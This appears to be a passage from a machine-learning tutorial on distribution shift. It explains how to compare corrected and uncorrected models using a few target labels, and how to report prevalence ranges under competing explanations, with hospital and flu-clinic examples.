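Weighting always performed close to the best method, which is useful when the type of shift is unknown. Most of the gain, however, came from adding a few target labels to the source data. Across the seven tasks in this experiment, weighting beat unweighted pooling by at most 0.7 points. On the digits, training on the target alone was slightly better than either, and on the diabetes survey the source model was almost as good as any other option. These simpler options are therefore worth trying before learning weights.

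### Comparing the correction with the uncorrected model

Whatever the remedy, the user should finalize the predictions of the corrected and uncorrected models before comparing them on target labels that were not used to choose or fit the correction. Only cases where the two models disagree can show which is better. For example, suppose the hospital with the new scanner compares its uncorrected detector with one corrected by prior reweighting, which also flags the borderline group. The two differ only on that group, which is 8% of patients, so the uncorrected detector makes fewer errors if fewer than half of the group are ill.

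The true share was 37%. If the hospital labelled 25 randomly chosen borderline patients, it would wrongly prefer the corrected detector about 9% of the time. To find 25 borderline patients in a random sample of all patients, it would have to label about 300. But the hospital can't estimate either detector's overall accuracy from borderline patients alone, so it also needs some labels from the other groups if it wants to report accuracy.

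Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, build a selection method on this principle. It groups inputs by the competing models' predictions, requests labels where the models disagree, and stops when the remaining budget could not change the choice. One correction they studied recalculates a network's internal averages from incoming images and combines the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches arrived mixed together, but its accuracy was only 22.6% when images of the same class arrived together, against 50.9% for the unchanged model. Using a few labels to choose a model for each batch gave 51.3%. On another collection, always applying a correction lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Applying it only when it made fewer errors on the labelled examples reduced the loss to 0.35 points.

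Choosing between corrections that perform about equally well takes many more labels. When Zhang and colleagues compared two corrections on brightened and compressed images, 75 randomly chosen labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one. The wrong choice then lowers accuracy only slightly, and it is reasonable to keep the uncorrected model unless a correction shows a clear advantage.

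The comparison also goes out of date. In a simulation where the relation between predictions and labels suddenly reversed, a selector that relied on its old labels requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving old labels steadily less weight brought accuracy back to 68%. A clinic that confirmed an outbreak in January should test some patients again in March before continuing to use the correction.

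### Reporting a range when there are no target labels

If the clinic cannot test anyone for flu, it can still work out the result under each plausible explanation and report them all. Suppose it has seen 100 patients, of whom 50 cough:

| Explanation | Prevalence | 95% interval from the cough rate | Chance of flu with a cough | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 34–66% | 80% | Laboratories nearby report a matching rise in flu |
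| New booking rules (covariate shift) | 17% | 14–19% | 31% | Records show that the rules changed when the cough rate rose |
| Smoke (neither) | 10% | Fixed by assumption | 16% | Air quality worsened and flu reports stayed flat |

The intervals account only for sampling error in the new cough rate. The interval for covariate shift is about one-sixth as wide as the other because, under that assumption, the prevalence estimate barely depends on the cough rate. This doesn't make it more credible. A larger sample would narrow both intervals but not the 33-point gap between the two estimates.

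The range from 17% to 50% is therefore not a confidence interval, and values outside it are possible. Allowing for smoke lowers the bottom of the range to 10%, and mixtures of causes could give other values. A report should state the assumption behind each figure and not average the figures unless the clinic has grounds for saying how likely each explanation is.

Sometimes the decision is the same across the range. In an outbreak, if the clinic treated everyone who coughs, it would treat 400 people with flu and 100 without it per 1,000 patients. Under the new booking rules, it would treat 154 with flu and 346 without it. If missing a case is more than 2.25 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the clinic should treat in both situations and doesn't need to know which one it is in. If smoke is also plausible, that threshold rises to 5.25, because in that situation the clinic would treat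 80 people with flu and 420 without it.

If the decision does depend on the explanation, the clinic needs outside evidence before it acts on either figure. To act on 50%, it should have signs of an outbreak, such as laboratory reports, and reason to think that flu still causes coughs as often as before and that nothing else has made coughs more common. To act on 17%, it should know that it selected patients by cough alone and that flu did not become more common at the same time. Fever records can help rule out an explanation, but they could not distinguish a flu outbreak from the second virus described earlier, so the clinic should test some coughing patients if it can, even if only ten.
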